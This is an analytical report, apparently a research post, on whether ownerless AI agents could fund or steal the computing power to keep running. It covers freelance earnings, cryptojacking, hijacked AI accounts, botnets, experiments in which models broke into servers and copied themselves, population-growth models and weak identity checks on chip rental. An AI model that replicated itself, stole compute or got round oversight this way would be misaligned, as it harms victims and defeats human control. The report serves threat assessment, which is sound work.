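Ownerless agents doing lawful work would avoid launderers' fees and much of the attention from police. The most open market for this work is freelance platforms, websites where clients post jobs, freelancers bid for them and the platform keeps part of the payment.

### The size of the market

Clients spent $914 million through Upwork in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of about $3.7 billion (Upwork, 2026). Upwork's revenue was $186 million, so it kept about 20% of what clients paid. Its rival Fiverr had revenue of $90.9 million in the same quarter, according to *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026). If Fiverr also kept 20%, its clients would be spending $1.8 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because some of Fiverr's revenue comes from a services business instead of commissions.

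The two platforms therefore handle at most $5.5 billion a year, six to seven times what ransomware gangs take in. Freelancers earn a lot more outside the platforms, but much of that work comes through personal contacts, which an ownerless agent would not have.

Freelance platforms are losing the simple jobs that AI agents could do most easily and keeping the harder ones. Upwork's managers told investors that AI automation of less complex jobs had reduced the number of active clients, and they cut their 2026 revenue forecast from $775 million to $740 million, according to StockStory's *5 Insightful Analyst Questions From Upwork’s Q2 Earnings Call* (2026). AI explains only part of the cut, because changes to Google search also kept clients away. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reports that Fiverr also lowered its forecast and is moving towards more complex projects. Spending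 per client on Upwork rose 8% in a year, to $5,418.

### Tests on real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how much of this work agents can do. It tested them on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes the design. The researchers collected 550 projects from Upwork freelancers and kept 240, including 3D models, videos and data analysis. The average project had cost $632.60 and taken 28.9 hours; the medians were $200 and 11.5 hours. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three reviewers compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent's work passes if most of the reviewers think a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

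The best agent passed 2.5% of projects when the index came out in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The top score is now 41.3%, for Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 21.3% for the company's Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

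Some of the improvement by July came from spending more on each attempt. The original tests allowed $30 per project, while the Center for AI Safety later allowed $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5. It also gave agents better software and added a second agent to criticise the first one's work.

The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do, since it covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and excludes projects that involve dealing directly with the client. Brand and Burnham (2026) add in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so a high score would not mean that AI could do a whole job.

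As a rough estimate, Fable 5.2 could deliver about 15% of the work on the two platforms, worth $800 million a year. This assumes that clients spend equally on all 64 categories and that agents can do none of the work in the 41 the index omits. Ownerless agents would more likely run an open-weight model such as Kimi K3, which early assessments put level with Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and at that success rate agents could deliver 3% of the work, worth about $160 million a year.

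The same models score much higher on other tests. Fable 5.1 passed only 17.9% of the index's projects but scored 68.6% on tasks in banking, law and consulting, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*. The earlier estimates of K3's cost per finished job used its score on a version of that test, so they are probably too low for freelance work.

Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra averaged 65%, according to *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026). But that score includes credit for partly finished work, and a client is unlikely to pay a proportional share of the fee for an unfinished logo. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

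### Records of agents earning money

OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark, from early 2025, tested models on 1,488 software jobs from Upwork with real prices totaling $1 million. The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did work worth about $400,000, though nobody paid for it. More than half of the $1 million was for choosing between other people's proposals, which clients would seldom trust a stranger to do.

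Actual earnings are much smaller. Qu and colleagues cite a report of an agent that wrote and published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. That is about 10 cents a post, or $1.19 an hour if the agent ran all week. This would easily pay for running a copy of DeepSeek V4-Pro but not a copy of K3, which costs $1.82 an hour. One week is too short to show that the income would last, and a thousand copies publishing two million posts a week would compete for the same readers.

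Running a business has proved difficult for AI agents. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests agents in business, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, partly because Claude sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. A second phase with newer models went better. People stocked the shelves in both phases, so any profit would have depended on human help.

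Andon Labs also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine. The best early models made a profit on average, but every model's business collapsed in some runs. The original simulation had no rival sellers, so it is a poor guide to profits in a competitive market.

Some agents have become rich without selling anything. In 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in bitcoin to a chatbot called Truth Terminal. Strangers then sent it a cryptocurrency token, and speculation drove up the token's price, largely because of the publicity around the chatbot. Later chatbots could not expect the same attention. Truth Terminal's human creator also still oversaw its accounts.

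Qu and colleagues also cite several studies of trading agents, but an agent needs capital to trade. At a 10% annual return, it would need $22,000 to cover the $2,200 a year that one copy of V4-Pro costs, and $159,000 for one copy of K3. Few traders can rely on 10%, and copies of one agent would tend to make the same trades at the same time, which worsens the price each gets.

### A break-even case for freelancing

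The break-even condition from the first section takes a simple form for freelance work:

$$\text{profit per day} = n\,[\,s\,p\,(1-f) - c\,]$$

Here $n$ is the number of projects attempted per day, $s$ is the success rate, $p$ is the price, $f$ is the platform's share and $c$ is the running cost of an attempt. If the platform keeps 20%, a successful project at the index's average price brings in $506.

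The table uses the Center for AI Safety's spending limits as the cost of an attempt and applies Fable 5's limit to Fable 5.2. The row for K3 assumes Opus 4.8's success rate and 24 hours on rented chips, the center's time limit.

| Model | Success rate | Expected income, average project | Cost per attempt | Profit, average project | Profit, $200 project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $32 | $50 | −$18 | −$40 |
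| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $42 | $50 | −$8 | −$37 |
| Kimi K3 (assumed) | 8.3% | $42 | $44 | −$2 | −$30 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $80 | $150 | −$70 | −$125 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $209 | $150 | $59 | −$84 |

These costs are on the high side, because most attempts stayed below the limits. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 cost an average of $26.54 per task on a set of standard benchmarks. If a freelance project cost that little to complete, the model would make $40 even on a $200 project.

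Profitability depends on the agent's success rate. At a cost of $150 per attempt, an agent breaks even on an average project if it succeeds 30% of the time. Fable 5 succeeded about half that often, while Fable 5.2's success rate is well above 30%. Abolishing the platform's fee would help much less than raising the success rate, since Opus 4.8 would go from losing $8 per attempt to making about $3.

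An agent could improve its results by choosing large projects, since the Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that took people longer. Knowing when it has failed would be harder. An AI judge that the center built passed 18.8% of Opus 4.8's work, more than twice as much as human reviewers did. An agent with similar judgement would send clients a lot of work they would reject.

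For rejected work, the formula includes only computing time, but a client who gets a bad logo can also ask for a refund and leave a bad review. Fable 5.2 would disappoint about 59 clients in every hundred, and K3 would disappoint 92 at the assumed success rate. A freelancer with either record would soon struggle to find work, so $n$ would fall towards zero even if each attempt was profitable on average.

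### Why each copy would earn less

Even if clients were very patient, the number of available projects would limit earnings. If Upwork's average project costs the same as the index's average, the platform handles about 15,800 projects a day. A thousand copies that each attempted one project a day would need to win 6% of Upwork's projects, and 10,000 copies would need to win 63%.

If agents running K3 won all $160 million of the work they could deliver, they would have $130 million after fees. That would cover the running costs of about 8,000 copies, with nothing left to save. With 16,000 copies, each would earn half of its running costs.

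Prices would probably fall as well, because clients can use the same models directly. Latent.Space's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes that model as an AI engineer available for less than $6 an hour. A client who used Fable 5.2 at $150 an attempt would pay an average of $363 per successful project, and would have little reason to pay an unknown agent much more.

Ownerless agents running K3 would sell their work at a price set by a better model. A $363 project would bring in $290 after fees, so with an 8.3% success rate, an attempt would earn $24 on average and cost up to $44. Agents using the cheaper V4-Pro would spend about $6 on an attempt of the same length and could break even with a 2% success rate, but hardly any client would accept a 98% failure rate.

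But many clients don't want to operate a model themselves. Upwork's figures support this, with clients spending $112 million on freelancers with AI skills in the third quarter, 55% more than a year earlier. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork published in November 2026, finds that AI-related projects involve larger budgets and more hours. An agent might earn a margin on the same service if it built a reputation, worked in a niche with few competitors, or delivered in an hour what takes a person a week.

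These advantages are hard to extend to many agents. A copy of an agent has the same skills, but its new account starts without reviews. A thousand copies would soon crowd a niche, and clients can get the same speed by running the model themselves. The growing demand is also for people who can work out what a business needs and take responsibility for the result. A single well-established agent could plausibly earn enough to support itself this way, but agents in a large population would mostly sell their labour for close to what they cost to run.

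### Identity and payment

To earn money online, an agent needs an account and a way to receive payment. Platforms, banks and payment companies generally want to know which person or company they are paying, and they have had more reason to check since North Korean IT workers began taking remote jobs under false identities. Qu and colleagues point out that agents have no legal identity, which makes ordinary banking difficult. Some clients will pay an unidentified seller in cryptocurrency, but that market is much smaller than Upwork's.

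Upwork has started to admit agents, though mainly as customers. Since August, agents have been able to draft job posts and search for freelancers through a direct connection to the platform, and freelancers can use AI tools to send proposals and finished work. A person or company is normally behind each account, so an agent that earned money through one would usually have an owner.

If identity checks and competition left ownerless agents with a tenth of the work that K3 could deliver, they would together earn about $13 million a year after platform fees. That would pay for about 800 copies of K3 or 5,900 of V4-Pro. The tenth is a guess, and the true share could easily be close to zero. At K3's assumed level of ability, they could earn at most the full $130 million. Better open-weight models would raise that ceiling, but clients could download those models too.

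## How much computing power can be stolen, and what it can run

AI agents can steal computing power instead of earning the money to rent it. They then don't need anyone to launder money for them or a seller willing to deal with them. But the owner can take the chips back without notice, and most of the devices that criminals hijack are too weak to run a large model.

### What miners make from stolen computers

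Criminals have long made money through cryptojacking, the use of other people's computers without permission to mine cryptocurrency. Miners receive new coins for doing the calculations that keep a blockchain running. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) analysed 1.2 million malicious mining programs from 2007 to 2019. The wallets found in these programs had received a total of about 741,000 coins of the cryptocurrency Monero, worth roughly $58 million and making up over 4.3% of all the Monero in circulation.

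Averaged from Monero's launch in 2014, crypto-mining malware earned about $12 million a year worldwide, and a few campaigns earned most of it. This estimate depends on when the criminals sold their coins, and it excludes mining in web browsers. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (2018) found that Coinhive, a company whose scripts mined Monero on website visitors' computers, was making about $150,000 a month at $120 a coin. At Monero's peak of $400 earlier that year, the same coins would have been worth over $500,000. Some websites used such scripts as an alternative to advertising, so not all of this was theft.

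Cryptojackers have since moved from browsers towards cloud servers. *CryptoGuard* (2025) describes cloud cryptojacking as a greater threat because the cloud offers almost unlimited computing power. Sysdig reports that one group used a hijacked cloud account to start more than 500 mining machines in 20 seconds.

The victim's bill can be far larger than what the thief earns by mining. Anyone can mine, so competition keeps the reward close to what the most efficient miners spend on equipment and electricity, and a cloud customer pays much more than that. An H100 uses about 0.7 kilowatts, which costs 7 cents an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose, for example, that mining brought in twice the cost of the electricity. The thief would make 14 cents an hour while the victim paid $3.92, the median on-demand price. Mining is unlikely to earn more than the rental price for long, because people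 would then rent chips to mine legally.

An agent that runs a model on the same chip saves the rent, so a stolen hour could be worth up to $3.92 to it. The hour could be worth more to an agent that nobody will rent to, if its work earns more than the rent. However, miners can use a much wider range of machines, because Monero's algorithm suits ordinary processors, while an agent needs a chip with enough memory for its model.

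### Hijacked AI accounts

Thieves can also steal access to a hosted model, leaving the account's owner with the bill. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) draws on investigations by Google's security company Mandiant. Sugue (2026) reports the main figures in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*. In some cases, charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day. In another case, criminals ran up almost $1 million in model costs on one company's account while selling unlimited access for about $60 a month. They would have had to sell nearly 17,000 monthly subscriptions to take in that much.

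An agent that used the stolen access itself would get its full value. The table shows how many copies of Claude Opus 5 each victim's bill could have paid for while the theft lasted, at the earlier estimate of $11.21 per copy-hour. The startup's case comes from Techzine's *Misused Gemini API key results in sky high AI costs for startup*. The idle project's case comes from its owner's forum post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle*. The 2024 case comes from Sysdig.

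| Victim | Bill | Duration | Copies running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud customer, 2024 | $30,000 | 3 hours | 890 |
| Three-person startup, February 2026 | $82,314 | About 2 days | 150 |
| Idle prototype project, April 2026 | $6,000 | 40 minutes | 800 |
| Companies in Google's report, 2026 | Over $100,000 | 1 day | 370 |

The startup normally spent $180 a month, so its charges over two days equaled about 38 years of its usual spending. Sugue also reports a case with more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. At roughly 100 requests per agent per hour, that would be enough to run over 600 agents for that period.

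These rates don't last. Google's automated systems suspended the idle project shortly after its costs jumped, and a customer can stop a thief even sooner by setting a spending cap. A group would need to steal another $100,000 of access every day to keep 370 copies of Opus 5 running, and the provider could still read what the group's agents were doing.

There seems to be no good estimate of how much computing power is stolen worldwide. Techzine's *First large scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports 35,000 attack sessions on researchers' decoy AI services between December 2025 and January 2026, or about 970 a day. These attacks show strong demand for stolen access, but they are weak evidence of how much computing power criminals obtain.

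### From hijacked devices to H100s

Botnets involve many more machines. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes, according to Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026). The takedown probably also cut the botnet off from over 10 million other devices, including karaoke machines and healthcare devices. Google concluded that the boxes' manufacturer had installed the malware.

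The botnet's operators made money by renting the owners' internet connections to people who wanted to hide their location, and by committing advertising fraud. Krebs on Security's *Is Your Android TV Streaming Box Part of a Botnet?* (2025) describes a similar use of the Superbox, a device that large American retailers sold for about $400. Such a box can be valuable to criminals even though its processor is worth very little.

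A count of devices can be converted into computing power with

$$\text{H100-hours} = D \times s \times r \times h$$

where $D$ is the number of devices, $s$ is the share with a chip that can run a useful model, $r$ is that chip's power relative to an H100, and $h$ is the number of hours of use before somebody discovers the theft.

For TV boxes, $s$ is practically zero because they typically have a few gigabytes of memory, while even DeepSeek-V4-Flash takes up 160 gigabytes. If memory didn't matter and each box had a ten-thousandth of an H100's computing power, all 1.3 million would add up to 130 H100s.

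An equally large botnet of home computers would be much more useful. The calculation below assumes that 5% of them have a suitable gaming chip with a tenth of an H100's power. The best such chip, the RTX 5090, rents for 18% as much as an H100, and most are weaker. The calculation also assumes that the theft lasts 30 days and that the computers are on eight hours a day.

The comparison is with 300 hijacked H100s running around the clock in a data centre for ten days. Ten days is the median time a company takes to detect an intrusion, according to Mandiant, as cited in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026).

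| | Home computers | Data-centre chips |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 1.3 million | 300 |
| Share with a usable chip | 5% | 100% |
| Power relative to an H100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| H100-equivalents while running | 6,500 | 300 |
| Hours before discovery | 240 | 240 |
| H100-hours | 1.56 million | 72,000 |
| Rental value at $2.35 an hour | $3.7 million | $170,000 |

The result for home computers could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, because it multiplies several guesses. Thieves may keep data-centre chips for less than the assumed ten days, since the owners usually have other work for the chips to do. Even at ten days each, a group that wanted to hold 300 chips at a time would have to replace about 30 a day. Doing so for a year would save it $6.2 million in rent.

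H100-equivalents are also a crude measure of how many agents the chips can run. Nvidia's test with DeepSeek V4-Pro implies about 420 copies on 300 H200s, which have more memory than H100s. At the loads vLLM measured, 300 GB300s would run 6,400 copies of V4-Pro or 900 of Kimi K3. A thief who found the newest chips could therefore run far more copies than the chips' arithmetic speed suggests.

### Why home computers cannot replace a data centre

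The 65,000 home computers with suitable chips could each run a small model. Air and colleagues note that the 27-billion- and 35-billion-parameter models they tested fall below Epoch AI's size limit for consumer chips. If each computer were on for a third of the day, about 22,000 copies would be running at any time. They would be much less capable than K3, since models of this size can take up to a year to match the frontier.

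To run K3, the home computers would have to split the model between them, with each chip holding a slice and passing its results to the next. The weights take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill 44 gaming chips with 32 gigabytes each and leave no room for the agents' histories. If every transfer over the internet took 30 milliseconds, one token would take 1.3 seconds. The home computers would need 16 hours to write the roughly 44,000 tokens that a copy on vLLM's servers writes in an hour. Many copies could take turns using the chain, which would raise the total output, but each would still be extremely slow.

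The chain would also keep breaking. If each computer has a 99% chance of staying on for the next hour, the chance that all 44 do is $0.99^{44}$, or 64%. Spare computers could take over from those that drop out, but every replacement would first need its slice of the weights.

Training is harder still, because the machines must repeatedly combine the updates they compute from different pieces of text. V4-Pro's 1.6 trillion parameters take up 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. Uploading that much over a home connection at 20 megabits a second takes 15 days. Dividing the upload among a hundred homes cuts this to under four hours, but a training run needs thousands of such exchanges. Sending compressed updates less often would help, though probably not enough for a model of this size. Even with perfect connections, the botnet's 6,500 H100-equivalents, running eight hours a day, would need about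 210 days to complete V4-Pro's pre-training.

### Two tests of agents that copy themselves

The conversion takes the number of stolen machines as given. Two experiments from 2026 tested whether agents could take over machines and set up copies of themselves without human help.

Air and colleagues prompted open-weight models to break into a vulnerable server and install working copies of themselves there. They ran over 1,000 trials and counted a trial as a success if the new copy answered requests. Excluding refusals, Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33% of attempts on a single A100 chip, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% on two H100s. If refusals count as failures, the larger model's rate falls to 7%.

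Closed models improved quickly. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, up from 6% for Opus 4 nine months earlier. Both installed a copy of Qwen because they had no access to their own weights. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from one machine to three others across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt.

In separate tests of longer chains, the 122-billion-parameter model's success rate fell to 9% on the second machine and 6% on the third. If success on each machine is independent of the others, one attempt in a thousand would get through all three without a retry.

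The other experiment, led by University of Toronto researchers, released an agent into an isolated network of 33 machines. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) reports 15 runs of seven days each, using an open-weight model that fits on one A100. On average, the agent gained administrator-level control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. Only five machines were designated as having an AI chip, and copies on the others sent their requests to a model running elsewhere.

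Guan and colleagues conclude that each new infection costs the attacker nothing, because the agent runs on stolen chips. But 28 of the 33 machines could add no useful computing power. As the agent spreads to such machines, more copies have to share the same chips. While those chips are being used to spread the agent, they also can't be used to earn money.

Both tests used unusually easy targets. Every machine had at least one known type of weakness, and neither test included active defences. Air and colleagues told the agent which server to attack and made sure that server had suitable chips. They expect the main difficulty would be finding such servers, since few servers exposed to the internet have suitable chips.

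In the main Toronto runs, the researchers ran the model entirely on a shared pool of chips because they did not have enough to equip every network. They separately tested the step this skipped, setting up a working model on a new chip, and the agent succeeded in 69% of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the spread look faster than it would be for an attacker starting with one chip.

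*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the Toronto test as better evidence that an agent can adapt than that it can stay hidden. It adds that ordinary measures such as fixing flaws and isolating infected machines would still interrupt the spread.

### When a population of copies grows

Crawley and Tanaka's growth model relates these success rates to the growth of a whole population of agents. The population grows only if $\kappa\,p(N) > \mu$, where $p(N)$ is the chance that a joint attempt by $N$ agents succeeds, $\kappa$ is the number of agents added per existing agent after a success, and $\mu$ is the fraction lost in the meantime. If the agents work alone, a fixed success rate $q$ replaces $p(N)$, and whether the population grows doesn't depend on the number of agents.

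If an attempt takes an hour, a success adds one copy, and a copy lasts ten days on average, then $\kappa$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 1/240. Agents working alone then need a success rate above 0.4% for their population to grow. Qwen3.6-27B succeeded 33% of the time in the laboratory, about 80 times that threshold. In the real world, the population would grow if the average copy could find and take over more than one suitable machine in ten days, but neither experiment shows whether it could.

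For agents that cooperate, Crawley and Tanaka use the formula

$$p(N) = 1 - (1 - p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N}{N_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{-\beta}$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate of a group of size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ measures how much extra agents help. In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.035.

If $\kappa$ is 0.5 and $\mu$ is 0.1, the group needs a success rate above 20% to grow. A group of 16 has a success rate of 10%, so it shrinks by 5% per attempt ($0.5 \times 0.1 - 0.1 = -0.05$). The success rate reaches 20% at about 463 agents, and a group of 5,000 grows by about 3% per attempt.

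A minimum size of 463 agents would be a weak safeguard against agents with money. Renting chips to run that many copies of V4-Pro costs about $2,900 a day, so a group could rent chips until it passed the threshold and then run on stolen ones. But the threshold depends heavily on $\beta$. Halving $\beta$ raises it to about 13,400 agents, and doubling $\beta$ lowers it to 86. Crawley and Tanaka do not claim to predict real populations, and the published data they found on agents doing cybersecurity tasks together covers groups of at most 16.

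Their assumption that targets never run out is harder to accept. In the Toronto test, the spread slowed as the agent approached the limits of the network and the remaining machines proved harder to take over. A simple way to include scarcity is to replace $\kappa$ with

$$\kappa(N) = \kappa_0\left(1 - \frac{N}{M}\right)$$

where $\kappa_0$ is the value of $\kappa$ when no targets have yet been taken, and $M$ is the number of agents that all the vulnerable machines within reach could run.

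With $\kappa_0$ at 0.5 and the other numbers unchanged, scarcity makes a large difference. If $M$ is 20,000, a group needs about 570 agents to start growing and levels off at about 4,800, less than a quarter of the places available. If $M$ is 10,000, the population shrinks at every size, because targets become scarce before cooperation helps enough to produce growth.

Those 4,800 agents would save about $11 million a year in rent if they all ran V4-Pro. Even this estimate assumes that owners who remove an agent leave their machines as vulnerable as before. If owners fix the flaws instead, $M$ falls over time, and the population eventually shrinks unless new vulnerable machines appear as quickly. The loss rate, $\mu$, would probably also rise as the population grew, because defenders would respond to a larger threat, but Crawley and Tanaka's main model keeps it constant.

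## Whether the money could be turned into computing power

The running costs given earlier apply only if an ownerless agent can rent chips on the same terms as any other customer. It might instead pay more, lose its deposit or find that no supplier will deal with it.

### The 2024 debate

AI safety researchers debated whether AI agents could turn money into computing power in the comments under Segerie's 2024 post. Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, thought that crime by such agents would be hard to stop, but that stopping them from paying for computing power would be relatively easy. He argued that a group of agents spending large sums would have to deceive the police and everyone it dealt with, and that the more copies it ran, the easier it would be to find.

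Hjalmar Wijk, of the research institute METR, disagreed about the chips. He said that a large number, including data-centre chips such as the H100, were untracked, and that many sellers made very few identity checks. He thought that if agents could find people to act for them, it would take an extreme effort to keep the agents from getting any chips at all. Another participant said they had just rented three servers, each with eight H100s, without an identity check.

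Wijk did not claim that such agents could get 5% of the world's chips or compete with a well-resourced company. He thought the world could shut them out of most of the chip supply, and that their position would worsen as producers handled newer chips more carefully. Ngo and Wijk may therefore have disagreed less than the thread suggests, since Ngo was mainly concerned with large purchases and Wijk with small ones.

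Developments since then support Wijk's view on small purchases. One participant guessed that a capable model would take up 5 terabytes, which would need at least eight of those servers. Kimi K3 takes up only 1.4 terabytes, so it would fit on the three servers that somebody had rented without a check, leaving about half a terabyte for the agents' histories.

It has also become easier for agents to pay. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes both tools that give agents their own cryptocurrency wallets and a payment standard that lets websites charge agents in stablecoins. Companies built these for agents that have owners, but the same technology removes one practical obstacle for agents without owners.

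Wijk's concession about scale also looks right, because the leading developers have been adding computing power faster than the rest of the world. Ngo's main claim is untested, since no government is known to have tried to cut a rich, ownerless agent off from its suppliers. For part of 2026, a shortage of chips would have shut out most newcomers anyway.

### How much is for rent

In spring 2026, even ordinary companies with money had trouble renting chips. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked had none left. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some large suppliers had stopped renting out single servers, and some customers were paying $14 an hour for a B200 that Amazon could take back at short notice.

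A shortage like this is harder on new customers than prices alone would indicate. Existing customers renewed their contracts, so few chips came back on the market, and suppliers could choose among customers and demand larger upfront payments. A customer with no business history would have been among the last to be served.

Supply was still tight in the autumn. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand rates for four Nvidia chip models by 17–21% from 1 October, according to Scott (2026) in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*.

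Supply has since improved, at least in part. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Brokers say some AI start-ups committed to more servers than they need, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. The price trend is less clear. In the last week of November, the implied rental price of the B300 fell 5.7% while that of the B200 rose 4.7%, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026).

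The surplus seems to be mostly in small clusters. EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise* (2026) reports Elon Musk's view that smaller systems without fast links are getting cheaper, while clusters of at least 1,024 chips are scarce even at a premium. Musk has a financial interest here, because his company xAI rents an entire data centre to Anthropic and gains if customers believe large clusters are scarce. But his account would explain how some rents can fall while others rise.

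The world's total supply of computing power does not limit ownerless agents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were operating at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20–30% of that computing power. With the AI laboratories of Google and Meta included, the share was probably still below half.

Much of the rest isn't for rent, since Google and Meta also use chips for tasks like choosing advertisements. Excluding everything those two companies own and everything the other three developers use leaves very roughly 6 million H100-equivalents. A group of agents with the net income estimated for a leading ransomware operation, $26–45 million a year, could rent between 1,300 and 2,200 H100s at $2.35 an hour each. That is less than 0.04% of the 6 million.

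Such agents would run out of money long before they ran out of chips to rent. Renting 5% of the world's operating AI computing power, the share that Wijk did not expect them to reach, would cost about $16 billion a year at the same price. North Korea stole less than half that amount in 2026, its record year.

The share of computing power outside the leading developers is shrinking, however. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI has been quadrupling its computing power each year while the world total triples. If OpenAI and Anthropic together hold 20% of the total and both keep up that pace, they would have 40% in about two and a half years and about 80% in five. Epoch AI offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast. Even a small remainder would be enough for a few thousand copies, but agents would compete for it with every other customer the two companies had displaced.

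### From a few chips to a training cluster

Renting a few chips requires little trust on either side. A server with eight H100s costs about $28 an hour at advertised prices, so a supplier that bills by the hour loses little if a payment fails and has little reason to investigate the customer. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) tracked 209 suppliers and rated 84, which cover 95% of the market by volume. Identity checks at those 84 would reach nearly all rented computing power, but the other 125 could still serve many very small customers.

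A cluster for running hundreds of agents is a bigger commitment. Sixty-four chips at $5.45 an hour each cost $3.1 million a year, and a supplier that wants a quarter in advance would ask for about $760,000. The supplier is setting aside chips it could promise to another customer, so it has good reason to check that this one will still be paying in six months. According to SemiAnalysis, most large suppliers want a contract of at least a year and prefer two or three.

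Paying in advance is a particular problem for an ownerless agent because it can't sue a supplier that keeps the money. Marino and Juels note that banks can often reverse a mistaken payment, whereas a blockchain payment is final. They also give examples of agents losing money in ways that didn't involve a supplier. In one case, an agent meant to tip somebody $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000.

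A serving cluster doesn't need the scarce fast links. Wijk considered a 10-terabyte model split across 20 servers, each of which does its part of the calculation and passes about 32 kilobytes per token to the next. A connection of one gigabyte a second could carry roughly 30,000 tokens a second. At half that rate, each server would use 20–25% of its arithmetic capacity, which is respectable, though Wijk called the result borderline. A model that did less arithmetic per token would leave more of the capacity idle.

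Training needs fast links between servers because the chips must keep exchanging updates. For DeepSeek V4-Pro, each update is about 3.2 terabytes. If the run processes 100 million tokens between updates, it makes 330,000 of them, or one every 12 seconds over 45 days. If 40 servers split each update, each has to send 80 gigabytes, which takes 80 seconds at one gigabyte a second. The chips would spend most of the run waiting, so a developer would have to pay for faster links or accept a much slower run.

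The usual contract terms are also poorly suited to a single training run. V4-Pro's run would use 10,000 H800s for about six weeks and cost $26 million. If the supplier requires a one-year contract, the total rises to $206 million, and paying a quarter of that in advance would take $51 million, about twice the cost of the run. An established developer would use the other ten and a half months for experiments it has to pay for anyway. A group of agents that wanted only one model would have to find another use for the remaining months or someone to take over the contract.

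Cash may not be enough to get the largest contracts. Suppliers often borrow to build a cluster and offer the customer's contract as security, so lenders also care about the customer's finances. Sometimes a large cloud company signs the contract and passes the chips on to an AI developer, because lenders trust the cloud company more. Ownerless agents have no audited accounts or credit rating to show a lender.

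The supplier also learns far more about a large customer. AI developers help choose the storage, networking and processors for clusters built for them, so the two companies' staff are in contact for months. SemiAnalysis finds that suppliers now concentrate on a few such deals instead of dozens of small ones. Somebody at the supplier would almost certainly ask who the customer was and where its money came from. I think Ngo was right about this, although the obstacle is ordinary commercial caution more than law enforcement.

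### Identity checks and chip rules

Most existing identity rules apply to money rather than chips. Marino and Juels regard the points where people exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money as among the few where authorities can control it. The laundering estimates already include the cost of getting past those points. The rules do not generally require companies that sell computing power to check their customers as a bank would.

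In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report any that trained large AI models that could help in cyberattacks. The department had not issued a final version by mid-2025, so estimates should not depend on the rule being in force. The proposal has no full identity check for American customers and does not cover foreign providers that sell only their own capacity. It is also based on the assumption that a person or company is behind every account.

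In November 2026 the United States also introduced a licensing rule for chips that supply computing power to Chinese companies, but the rule concerns the customer's nationality, not whether an agent has an owner.

The rule could still affect ownerless agents by making large anonymous purchases harder, because data centres would have to identify their large customers to check whether they are Chinese. It could also slow the Chinese developers that publish most of the best open-weight models, which would affect ownerless agents whether or not they rented any chips. In the short run, the rule might make small purchases easier if data centres that lose Chinese customers have chips to spare.

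### What a dollar buys at each scale

For a customer renting a few chips, the gap between advertised and negotiated prices gives a rough measure of the penalty. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the median advertised price in mid-October at $3.53. A customer paying that price pays 29% more than the $2.74 transaction price and gets 78 cents' worth of computing power per dollar. Any small customer might pay this premium, and there is no data on whether ownerless agents would pay more.

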